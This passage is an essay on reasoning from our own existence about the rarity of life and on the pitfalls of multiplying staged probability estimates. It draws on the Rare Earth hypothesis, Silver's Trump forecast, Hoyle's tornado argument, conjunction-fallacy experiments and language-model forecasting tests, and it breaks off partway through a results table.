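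Whitmire treats us like the contestant, and Carter treats us like the reporter. We resemble the contestant because we know the result for one particular planet. But the contestant existed before the tosses and could have seen tails, whereas nobody was on Earth before life began to see whether it would.

Whitmire's other main example is conception. Suppose a couple has an 85 percent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 percent chance with it. If you start out thinking your parents were equally likely to have used it or not, your existence makes it 99 percent likely that they didn't. The answer is right, but the reporter would agree with it. Couples of both kinds exist, and most children come from those who don't use contraception. With life, the question is whether it starts easily on all Earth-like planets or on hardly any, so the two kinds of planet don't exist side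 by side. In 2025 Whitmire changed the example to ask whether conception is easy for humans in general. That is closer to the question about life, but it persuades only people who already treat their existence as the contestant treats three heads.

### What our existence can rule out

Carter's exception for a barn with very few mice also applies to planets. If life is so rare that it would probably arise nowhere, our existence is evidence against that hypothesis. Brewer and colleagues calculate that the likelihood of our existence is proportional to 1 − e⁻ᴺ, the chance that at least one planet produces observers. That chance is almost 1 whether N is 10 or 10 billion, so our existence does not favour either value, as Carter argued. But if N is 0.01, the chance is only about 0.01, so our existence favours an N of 10 over 0.01 by about 100 to 1.

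We can therefore infer something from our existence about the expected number of successes, but not about p, the probability of success per planet. Even if p were 10⁻³⁰, a universe with 10³² suitable planets would have an expected 100 successes.

Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, argues that if life is extremely rare, its existence is evidence that reality is larger than it seems. His main candidate for this larger reality is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which different possible outcomes each happen in their own branch. Life can then be very unlikely in any given branch but almost certain to arise in some branch. Baxter assumes that life is rare, so his argument gives no reason to believe that it is. But it shows that a very small p can be compatible with our existence.

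### A lower limit from one success

Baak and Snoek use the same formula to set a lower limit on N, which they define as the expected number of civilisations active now in the observable universe. They count humanity as one observed success and ask how small N could be before even one success would be surprising. For a limit at 95 percent confidence, they find the N at which the chance of at least one civilisation is 5 percent:

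1 − e⁻ᴺ = 0.05, so N = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051

If N were below 0.051, more than 95 out of 100 universes like ours would have no civilisation at present, so 0.051 is a lower limit at 95 percent confidence. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that N is above 0.051, because that probability would also depend on how plausible each value of N was beforehand. By the same reasoning, 0.01, the expected number Frank and Sullivan used for their pessimism line, is a lower limit at 99 percent confidence.

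Baak and Snoek then applied the limit to their reproduction of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's model, in which "alone" means N is below 1. We were alone in the observable universe in 26 percent of runs. Nearly all of those runs, about 24 percent of the total, had an N below 0.051. After Baak and Snoek removed them, we were alone in only 2.4 percent of the remaining runs.

The share of cases in which we are alone in the Galaxy fell much less, from 48 to 32 percent. The limit for the Galaxy is only 8 × 10⁻¹³ expected civilisations, so it is easily compatible with the Rare Earth hypothesis.

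Removing runs outright is crude, because an N of 0.050 is hardly less plausible than an N of 0.052. The usual Bayesian method would instead weight each run by 1 − e⁻ᴺ. But that would reduce the 2.4 percent to less than 1 percent, so the sharp cut-off doesn't explain why the result is so low.

Baak and Snoek say that their result depends on accepting Whitmire's objection to Carter, but a weaker assumption is enough. Whitmire claims that our existence favours an easy origin of life over a hard one even if both would produce observers somewhere. The lower limit only excludes hypotheses under which there would probably be no observers at all, and Brewer and colleagues' formula also counts against those hypotheses.

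### The chance of a second civilisation

If at least one civilisation exists, the chance that there are two or more is

P(two or more | at least one) = (1 − e⁻ᴺ − N × e⁻ᴺ) / (1 − e⁻ᴺ)

The numerator is 1 minus both the chance of no civilisations and the chance of exactly one. When N is 1, e⁻ᴺ is 0.368, so the chance of a second civilisation is 0.264/0.632, or 42 percent. It is 2.5 percent at the lower limit of 0.051 and 92.5 percent when N is 4. The court used the same formula in the appendix to *People v. Collins*.

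Baak and Snoek choose N = 1 as a conservative baseline because we have counted one civilisation. Counting one of something normally suggests an expected number of around 1, but no observer could have counted zero civilisations. If N were 0.1, about 95 percent of the universes with at least one civilisation would have exactly one. Our count therefore gives no special support to N = 1, and the 42 percent is best treated as an illustration.

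### Is the observable universe the right population?

Baak and Snoek use the observable universe instead of the Galaxy because the number of civilisations depends on the number of planets, and including all the stars available gives the most cautious limit. But the same reasoning applies to stars we cannot see. The observable universe is only the region from which light has had time to reach us, and astronomers have no evidence that the universe ends there. Any observers beyond it would also find that they exist.

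If the whole universe has K times as many planets as the observable part, and our existence shows only that there are observers somewhere, the lower limit on N for the observable part falls to 0.051/K. The table shows roughly how this would change the rebuilt model's result.

| Planets in the whole universe, relative to the observable part | Lower limit on N for the observable part | Runs in which we are alone in the observable part |
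|---|---|---|
| The same number | 0.051 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times as many | 0.00005 | About 7% |
| 10²⁰ times as many | 5 × 10⁻²² | About 22% |
| Infinitely many | None | 26% |

In an infinite universe, any probability above zero would produce observers somewhere, so our existence would not rule out even a very small one. The 2.4 percent figure is therefore correct only if the universe is not much larger than the part we can see.

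One could restore the original limit by replying that we know observers exist in the observable universe, not just somewhere. But we also know that they exist in this galaxy and on this planet. If we treated Earth as the whole population, the same method would give a planet like ours at least a 5 percent chance of success. That is close to Whitmire's conclusion, and anyone who rejects it needs a reason to apply the method to the observable universe but not to a smaller region.

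Counting only civilisations active now causes a similar problem. Suppose the average number active at any time is 0.001, far below the limit. If each lasts 10,000 years, about 1,000 will have arisen over 10 billion years. The limit excludes such a universe, even though it almost certainly produces observers at some point, and those observers would all see their own civilisation as active now. Counting every civilisation in history, as Frank and Sullivan did, avoids this problem.

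### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for such cases, both defined in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on the Fermi paradox. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) says we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all observers who actually exist, in the past, present or future. The self-indication assumption (SIA) says we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all possible observers.

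Suppose that the universe has either ten civilisations or ten billion, all the same size, and that both are equally plausible beforehand. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence doesn't change the odds, because there are observers in both cases. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence favours ten billion civilisations by a billion to one, because there would be a billion times as many observers we could have been.

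Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, distinguishes the SSA from the SIA by the alternative to our being here. Under the SSA, some other observer would have been selected, whereas under the SIA, we would never have existed. The reporter's reasoning about the coins therefore resembles the SSA, and the contestant's resembles the SIA.

The two rules lead to very different conclusions about a very small product. Suppose the whole universe has 10²² suitable planets and three values of p are equally plausible beforehand. The table gives the probability of each value once we take our existence into account. The SSA column includes the requirement that at least one observer exists.

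| Chance of success per planet | Expected successes | Probability under the SSA | Probability under the SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10²⁰ | 49.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 billion | 49.8% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.01 | 0.5% | 1 in 10²² |

Under the SSA, our existence is no evidence against a tiny product as long as the universe is large enough for some planet to succeed. The Rare Earth hypothesis meets this condition because it allows billions of successes across the observable universe. Under the SIA, a supporter of the hypothesis would need other evidence strong enough to overcome odds of around ten billion to one against it.

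When the number of planets is fixed, Whitmire's argument and the SIA both compare two hypotheses by the ratio of their values of p. Whitmire mentions the SIA, which he notes is controversial, as a possible further argument for an easy origin of life, but using both would count our existence as evidence twice.

Other evidence can limit how many civilisations the SIA favours. Olson combined the SIA with the observation that no expanding civilisation has taken over our galaxy. Our existence favours a high rate of such civilisations, but if the rate were too high, one would have reached us already. This narrows the rate to a range of a few orders of magnitude. If these civilisations expand at a speed v, and c is the speed of light, the chance that at least one is visible from Earth is 1 − (v/c)³. At half the speed of light, that is 87.5 percent. The calculation assumes that such expansion is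 possible. If it isn't, an empty-looking sky limits the SIA's estimate much less.

### Why the dispute continues

Both rules have consequences that many people find hard to accept. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, physicists are about to test two equally plausible theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" who follows the SIA tells them the test is unnecessary, because our existence already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely.

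Brewer and colleagues find the same problem with estimates of how common life is. They imagine a prisoner who has spent her whole life in a cell and considers every order of magnitude equally plausible for the probability of life. By this reasoning, she could conclude from her existence alone that life almost certainly arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. The astronomer Milan Ćirković examined several arguments for the SIA in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* and judged them flawed or inconclusive.

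Anyone who uses the SSA has to decide which observers to include, such as all humans, all intelligent beings or all conscious animals, and the choice can affect the answer. The rule also leads to the Doomsday argument. If each of us is a random sample from all the humans who will ever live, we are unlikely to be among the first. The total is then probably not vastly larger than the roughly 50 billion born so far, which suggests humanity may not last long. The SIA cancels this conclusion because it raises the probability of a larger total by exactly the same factor as the Doomsday argument lowers it.

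Brewer and colleagues propose combining the two. The chance that a particular observer exists is proportional to the number of observers, M, and the chance of selecting her from among them is 1/M. Multiplying these cancels M and leaves only the requirement that there is at least one observer. They also argue that which observers are included does not affect the conclusions, provided the group is large enough for the question. But they include the 1/M partly because they consider the conclusions without it inappropriate, and supporters of the SIA accept those conclusions.

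Observations cannot easily settle the matter, because the two sides can agree on everything a hypothesis predicts and still disagree about how strongly our existence supports it. Even Olson's prediction is not a decisive test, because if a survey of the whole sky found no expanding civilisations, a supporter of the SIA could lower the estimated rate and keep the rule.

Better evidence about life would make the choice of rule matter less. Walker (2017), in *Origins of Life*, describes two ways to get it: finding life that began independently of life on Earth, or understanding the origin of life well enough to calculate its probability.

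## Can the method be made to prove almost anything?

Anyone who multiplies probabilities has to choose how many factors to include. Critics object that dividing an outcome into enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, including everyday events and things that have already happened.

A commuter gets to work on time on 95 days out of 100. For that to happen, her alarm has to go off, she has to get up and find her keys, the bus has to come, and so on. Someone who lists ten such stages and gives each a cautious-sounding 80 percent will conclude that she has an 11 percent chance of being on time. With twenty stages, the chance falls to 1 percent, and he would get the same result even if she had already arrived on time.

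| Number of stages | Product if each estimate is 80% | Average estimate needed to get 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 11% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 1% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

Dividing an event into more stages doesn't change its probability. By the chain rule, the stages' conditional probabilities must still multiply to that probability, so they have to be closer to 1. If an event has probability P and n equally likely stages, each stage has a conditional probability of P^(1/n). The objection is that people don't raise their estimates enough when they add stages. The commuter could correct this from experience, because she knows how often her alarm fails. Nobody has such a record for the steps to complex life, and an estimate of 99.5 percent for one of them would sound reckless.

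### Trump's six stages

In August 2015, Nate Silver, the editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, argued in an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the convention. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each. The product is 1 in 64, or about 2 percent.

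By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Two more stages at 50 percent each would have given him a 25 percent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on the result, put it at 74 percent. He went on to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, used the case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people commit it in three ways.

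The most important error is conditioning too little on earlier successes. Silver should have made his fifth estimate assuming that Trump had already survived the scrutiny and outlasted most of his rivals. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates. Even people who know they should condition on earlier successes may do it too little, because imagining a surprising success changes our beliefs less than seeing one.

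A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in August there was a 10 percent chance that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he seemed. If he was, he had a 90 percent chance of passing each stage; otherwise, he had about a 46 percent chance. His overall chance at each stage, considered separately, is still 50 percent. But his chance of passing all six is 6 percent, rather than the 2 percent found by multiplying six 50 percent chances. Once he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 59 percent.

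People also avoid high probabilities. The markets' 74 percent corresponded to something like 90 percent for the delegates and 80 percent for the convention. Yudkowsky points out that these figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them, especially to readers who knew that 90 percent predictions often come true less than 90 percent of the time. Someone who refuses to give such high estimates can push any product towards zero by adding stages, and someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to add them.

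The remaining error is forgetting other routes to the outcome. Yudkowsky doesn't think this made much difference to Silver's forecast.

The gap between 25 and 74 percent may exaggerate Silver's mistake. The right August estimate for the last two stages is an average over all the ways Trump could have passed the first four. By March, bettors also knew how he had passed them, so part of the gap could reflect news that no forecaster had in August.

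Trump's nomination also cannot show that Silver's original 2 percent was wrong. If a forecaster's 2 percent estimates are all correct, about one in fifty of those events will still happen. Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting figure may have been reasonable. According to *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016), Silver later argued that he should have started at 10 to 12 percent. The nomination favours 12 percent over 2 percent by only six to one.

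Wang, who also analysed election data, agreed with Silver's admission that he had not built a real statistical model and had "acted like a pundit". Morris (2016) notes in Fortune that Silver's team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose campaigns had failed. On this account, the main problem was that the six estimates were based on little data, and multiplying them could not correct for that.

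### Is it really a fallacy?

Yudkowsky most harshly criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Kaufman replied that he had made each estimate assuming nothing had gone wrong earlier, and had considered only one route because it was far more likely than the others. He also denied wanting a low answer. Two friends had almost persuaded him that cryonics would work, and he became much more sceptical only when he did the calculation.

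A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought Kaufman had probably still conditioned too little. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that everything would go well up to the point of revival. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make a method of revival more likely. Kaufman had about 30 possible failures to consider, and adjusting each estimate for every such explanation would be very difficult.

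Other commenters objected to the name because it could mean either that dividing an event into stages is a fallacy or that the three errors are. Dividing an event into stages can't be a fallacy, because the chain rule guarantees that if the conditional probabilities are correct, so is their product, however many stages there are. Any error must be in the estimates or in the assumption that every stage is necessary. Yudkowsky nevertheless recommends never using this style of reasoning. His examples don't justify going that far, since a direct guess at the final probability can be just as wrong and gives critics fewer assumptions to check.

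Dependence may be a more common problem than missed routes. For many outcomes, the listed stages are all necessary, or nearly so, and other routes add little. But one person's estimates usually come from one general outlook, which may be wrong. Suppose someone predicts that a new restaurant will fail to get a licence, fail to find a good cook and fail to attract customers. If it gets the licence and the cook, he should trust his pessimism about the customers less, even if the three problems are unrelated. That correction is hard to make in advance.

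Arguments that join possibilities with "or" can inflate a probability in the same way. The commuter will be late if any one of ten things goes wrong. If each has a 20 percent chance and they are independent, her chance of being late is 89 percent. With twenty such things, it is 99 percent. An optimist about alien life could list twenty chemical routes to life, give each a 20 percent chance of being easy, and conclude that life almost certainly starts easily. But the routes might share the same obstacle, and 20 percent might be far too high for most of them. People seldom write out such a calculation and are more likely to say that there are many ways for something to happen, which leaves critics with no figures to question.

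### Hoyle's tornado

In 1981, the astronomers Fred Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe argued that life needs about 2,000 enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions. They put the chance of getting them all in a random trial at one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, equivalent to one in 10²⁰ for each enzyme, multiplied 2,000 times. Hoyle compared it to the chance of a tornado in a junkyard assembling a Boeing 747.

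He concluded that life on Earth had some other origin. *The Anthropic Principle and the Duration of the Cosmological Past* quotes his suggestion that it was "a deliberate intellectual act". He also inferred that the universe must be much older than astronomers think and that life came to Earth from space. But even an older universe with more places for life to begin would not make an event this improbable likely. With 10¹⁰⁰ independent trials, the chance would still be only one in 10³⁹⁹⁰⁰.

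The mistake is to require all the enzymes to appear in a single random trial. As the biologist John Maynard Smith objected, no biologist thinks complex structures arise in one step. Natural selection preserves partial successes. If we threw 100 dice together until they all landed on six, we would need about 10⁷⁸ throws on average. If we kept every six and threw only the remaining dice again, we would need about 29 rounds. Hoyle used the chance that each enzyme would form from nothing, but for most enzymes he needed the chance that they would evolve in organisms that already had others.

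He also underestimated how many molecules could do the job of each enzyme, but that error matters much less. Even if the number were a million times higher, the combined probability would still be one in 10²⁸⁰⁰⁰.

Correcting these mistakes does not show that life starts easily, because selection needs something that can already copy itself. *Fermi's Paradox* cites a calculation by the chemist Manfred Eigen for a chain of 1,000 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), about the length of a gene. There are four possible nucleotides at each position, so the chance of assembling one particular chain at random is 1 in 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰². The first self-copying molecule could have been far shorter, and many sequences might have worked, but nobody knows its length or how many sequences would have worked.

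### Thirteen witnesses

In *The Argument from Miracles* (2009), the philosophers Timothy and Lydia McGrew estimated a Bayes factor for each piece of evidence for the resurrection of Jesus and multiplied these factors together. Each factor is the probability of the evidence if the resurrection happened, divided by its probability if it did not.

They gave a factor of 100 to the women's reports of finding the tomb empty and seeing Jesus. According to *Probability and the Independence of Testimony*, a critical blog post, they gave a factor of 1,000 to the testimony of each of 13 disciples and another 1,000 to the conversion of Paul. The product is 10⁴⁴, of which the disciples contribute 10³⁹.

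The figure is a ratio of two probabilities, though critics sometimes describe such a figure as the chance that the disciples all hallucinated independently. Hallucinations are central to the ratio because the McGrews regard them as the best natural explanation for a disciple's testimony, though an extremely unlikely one. The ratio is not the probability of the resurrection, which also depends on how plausible the resurrection was before the evidence. The McGrews do not try to calculate that probability.

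The error is to multiply the 13 testimonies as though they were independent. A commenter in *A Bayesian Argument for the Resurrection of Jesus* objects that the disciples knew one another and were in contact. If several testimonies came from one shared experience, mistake or agreed story, together they would provide little more evidence than a single testimony.

The McGrews call independence a simplifying assumption and argue that allowing for dependence would strengthen their case. The disciples said that they had talked and eaten with Jesus as a group, so in the McGrews' view their hallucinations would have had to match in detail, which is even less likely than having separate ones. But this argument addresses only hallucinations, and dependence could also come from people influencing what others believed or later reported. Lydia McGrew acknowledges in *A Cumulative Case for the Resurrection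 of Jesus of Nazareth* (2020) that much of the force of arguments for a miracle comes from independent evidence.

*Probability and the Independence of Testimony* calculates how much the result weakens if the pieces of evidence aren't fully independent. It rounds the total up to 10⁴⁵ by giving all 15 pieces a factor of 1,000. If each piece after the first has a one in 2,000 chance of simply following from the first, the total falls to around 10 billion. But this calculation assumes that each piece had only a one in 1,000 chance of existing even if the resurrection happened. If the evidence was certain to exist in that case, the same one in 2,000 chance would leave the total above 10⁴².

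A doubt that applies to all the evidence at once weakens the case more. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a single shared cause links all 15 pieces, so that if one existed, the rest would too. To favour the McGrews, suppose also that the evidence was certain to exist if the resurrection happened, and that otherwise each piece had a one in 1,000 chance. Without a resurrection, the chance of all the evidence is then about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total Bayes factor is therefore about 100,000 instead of 10⁴⁵. More witnesses would barely raise it, because nearly all of that one in 100,000 chance comes from the shared cause.

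### The chance that the calculation is wrong

The same reasoning applies to any extremely small product. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure and accounts for almost all of it.

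Ord and colleagues were writing about the safety of particle accelerators. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Nobody can be that sure of the theories, the model and the arithmetic behind such a number.

Serious errors are fairly common in published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes. A theory can also be incomplete. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that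 radioactive decay heats its interior.

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis of an earlier accelerator used about 30 steps to calculate a risk of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. A list of 30 conditions for complex life has the same weakness, because each condition makes the product smaller but adds another chance that the product is wrong.

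Ord and colleagues accept that an error is generally as likely to make an estimate too high as too low, but they answer that when an estimate is extremely close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also consider the objection that their own argument might be flawed. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that we should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million. Their argument doesn't make every small probability suspect. We can trust a one in 100 million chance of winning a lottery, for example, because we know how the draw works.

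*Fermi's Paradox* reports a related point about the origin of life from the historian of science Iris Fry. Suppose a scientist says that the chance of life beginning was 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even under favourable conditions, but that it began naturally anyway. A creationist could reply that a supernatural origin is more plausible, because not even a convinced atheist can claim that the chance of being wrong about the supernatural is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Fry, who was not defending creationism, argued that the scientific study of life's origin has to assume that life is highly probable under suitable conditions.

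A probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would not establish a supernatural cause. Almost any alternative would be more likely than an explanation with that probability, but the alternatives also include an undiscovered chemical route and a simple mistake in the calculation. A small chance per planet is a problem only if there are too few planets for the event to be likely somewhere.

Model error also affects the average probability much more than it affects the chance that we are alone. Suppose a list of conditions gives a chance of 10⁻²⁰ per planet, but there is a 1 percent chance that the list is badly wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000. The average is then 10⁻⁵, and a galaxy with 100 billion planets has an expected million successes. But those successes occur only if the list is wrong, so there is still a 99 percent chance that no other planet in the galaxy has succeeded. We cannot be more confident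 that we are alone than we are in the list, however small the product of its probabilities.

### Does the Rare Earth list have the same faults?

Ward and Brownlee describe their own conditions as a "laundry list of potentially low-probability events or conditions". A critic could object that they could have kept adding items until the product was as small as they liked. But adding a condition is different from dividing an event into smaller stages. If animals need a large moon, including that condition should lower the estimate. If they don't, including it is a mistake about biology, and better estimates of how common large moons are won't fix it.

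Overlooking other routes to the same outcome is a more serious problem for Ward and Brownlee's list than it was for Silver's. A party's rules determine what a candidate must do to win a nomination, but Ward and Brownlee had to infer what animals need from a single planet that has them.

They are less guilty of avoiding high probabilities, because they expected several of their fractions to be large and never multiplied them all. Readers who supply the missing values with moderate-sounding guesses are more likely to make this mistake. Where astronomers have data, though, a low figure need not come from excessive caution. Surveys have found that roughly one star in ten has a giant planet like Jupiter or Saturn, whereas Silver's 50 percent was a judgement.

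Several fractions in the Rare Earth equation are shares of all planets rather than of the planets that meet the earlier conditions, so multiplying them treats the conditions as independent. Like the disciples' testimonies, some of the conditions may share a cause, such as the impact that formed the Moon. Others may make each other less likely, so correcting for dependence could raise or lower the estimate.

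Hoyle's mistake mostly does not apply here. Planets do not reproduce, so selection cannot combine a large moon from one with a magnetic field from another, and the conditions have to occur together. The exception is the fraction of planets with microbes that go on to develop animals. Estimating this fraction by multiplying the chances of each animal feature appearing from scratch would repeat Hoyle's mistake. The hard-steps model avoids it because each transition starts from the organisms that the previous one produced.

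Fry's objection also largely does not apply to Ward and Brownlee, since they think microbes arise easily. Ćirković argues in *Fermi's Paradox* that the objection would apply again if they claimed the later steps were astronomically unlikely. But their hypothesis does not need a probability anywhere near as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The chance that the list is wrong matters more. If each of nine conditions had a 90 percent chance of being essential, independently of the others, there would be only a 39 percent chance that all nine were. Yudkowsky's warnings apply to this product too, since Ward and Brownlee could be generally right or generally wrong about what animals need. Removing one or two conditions would not necessarily refute the hypothesis. If two were unnecessary and each had reduced the number of planets tenfold, an estimate of 50 planets with animals in the Galaxy would rise to 5,000.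 Animals would still be rare, at one planet in 100 million. But an estimate of 0.5 would rise to 50, and Earth would almost certainly not be the only planet in the Galaxy with animals.

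## Do estimates made in stages come out too low in practice?

Critics of staged estimates say that people give middling figures for each stage, so the product comes out too low. Psychologists have also found that people who judge a combination of events as a whole usually overestimate its probability, an error that multiplying would correct. Few studies have compared the two methods on real forecasts, so most of the evidence is indirect.

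### Judging several events at once

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. For example, one bet won if a marble drawn from a bag that was half red marbles was red. Another won only if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag in which nine marbles in ten were red and each marble was put back before the next draw. The chance of seven reds is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, yet most people preferred this bet to the one with a 50 percent chance.

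They made the opposite mistake with "or". A third bet was to draw at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag in which one marble in ten was red. This bet had a 52 percent chance of winning, but most people preferred the 50 percent bet. In both cases their judgements stayed too close to the chance for a single draw, which was 90 percent for the "and" bet and 10 percent for the "or" bet.

Later researchers also found that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, concluded that people use different strategies to judge that chance. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that people still overestimated it after gaining more experience with the separate events. Most people's answers looked more like a weighted average of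 the separate probabilities than like their product. The overestimation shrank when the researchers displayed the separate probabilities as a memory aid.

Someone who averages the probabilities of a long list of conditions, instead of multiplying them, will greatly overestimate the chance that all the conditions hold. An average can't be lower than the smallest probability in the list, but the product usually is. If twenty independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is only 12 percent.

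People sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy, which is to judge a combination more likely than one of its parts, though it never can be. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85 percent chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

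Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". To check, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes less sense, and 82 percent still rated the combination higher. The error persisted in other versions of the test, though two of them made it less common:

| Test | Share who preferred the combination |
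|---|---|
| Students choosing the more probable statement about Linda | 85% |
| Students choosing which statement to bet $10 on | 56% |
| Graduate students with several statistics courses, rating both statements | 36% |
| Doctors ranking a patient's likely symptoms | 91% |
| People predicting the tennis player Björn Borg's next Wimbledon final | 72% |

In the tennis question, people thought Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than simply to lose the first set. Borg had just won his fifth title, so an outcome in which he won the match seemed more typical of him. Extra detail can therefore make a prediction more convincing while making it less likely to come true.

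These experiments support multiplying probabilities when people would otherwise judge a detailed story by its coherence, but they don't show that a staged forecast will be accurate. Bar-Hillel's subjects could work out the exact chance of each draw, whereas a forecaster has to guess every factor and how each success would change the next one. If those guesses are too low, multiplying them correctly still gives too low an answer.

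### Splitting a possibility into parts

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave an average of 58 percent. Others judged the same category in three parts, and their averages were 22 percent for heart disease, 18 percent for cancer and 33 percent for other natural causes, which add up to 73 percent.

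Naming the parts probably helps people think of cases they would otherwise overlook. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect with words. Students estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing" but only about five with "n" as the second-last letter, even though every word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position.

Splitting can lower a staged estimate in this way when the stages amount to a list of things that could go wrong. Suppose an engineer thinks a space probe has a 20 percent chance of failing. A colleague asks her to consider the launch, engine, navigation, radio and landing separately, and she gives each a 10 percent chance of failing, provided everything before it worked. Her estimate of the probe's chance of success then falls from 80 percent to 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, and her estimate of its chance of failure roughly doubles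 to 41 percent.

She can't tell which figure to trust from the arithmetic alone, only by checking how often similar probes have failed. If about 40 percent have failed, the list reminded her of real dangers. If 20 percent have, she gave too much weight to each danger once she had named it.

A list can also leave things out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several branches removed. They should have attributed about 47 percent of failures to "all other problems", which now included the causes on the missing branches, but they attributed only 14 percent. People also judged a branch to be more important when it was split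 into two.

The final estimate will be too high if the Rare Earth list leaves out a condition that animals need, and too low if it leaves out another way for a planet to meet a condition. Someone studying the list will probably notice too few omissions of either kind, so the experiment gives no reason to expect an error in one particular direction.

### Does splitting a question improve forecasts?

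In a 2006 review, the forecasting researcher Michael Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little research on this question from the previous 25 years, and only a few studies that compared split forecasts with direct ones. In one of them, people predicted a series of figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. Lawrence and colleagues also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the smaller questions are less familiar than the original, or so numerous that people get tired.

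The blogger niplav (2024), who quotes the review, points out that splitting a series of figures is very different from multiplying the chances of several events. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) describes a study closer to this problem. People estimated the probability of an opponent's action directly and also answered simpler questions, and the researchers used four different models to combine the answers. The direct estimates were more accurate than one model's estimates. Combining the answers could also help people who knew little about the subject, because it made their forecasts less scattered. The benefit therefore depended on how the researchers combined the answers and on who gave them.

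Niplav tested multiplication itself, using the language model GPT-4 in place of people, on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that resolved after the model's training data ended. In one version, GPT-4 had to reply with only a probability. In the other, it had to list conditions that were together necessary and sufficient, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply those probabilities.

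The multiplied answers were better than the direct ones, though Niplav had expected the opposite. Their average log score was −0.206, compared with −0.439 for the direct answers, where 0 is perfect. With natural logarithms, this is like giving the outcome that occurred an 81 percent chance instead of 64 percent.

The comparison was not quite fair, because only the multiplying version let the model reason before it answered. Niplav suspects that multiplying does push forecasts towards zero but that the extra reasoning more than made up for it. Telling the model to think step by step might have worked even better.

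Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four language models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different instructions, and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The table shows some of the results.

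| Instruction | Average forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Just give a forecast | 45.3% | (baseline) |
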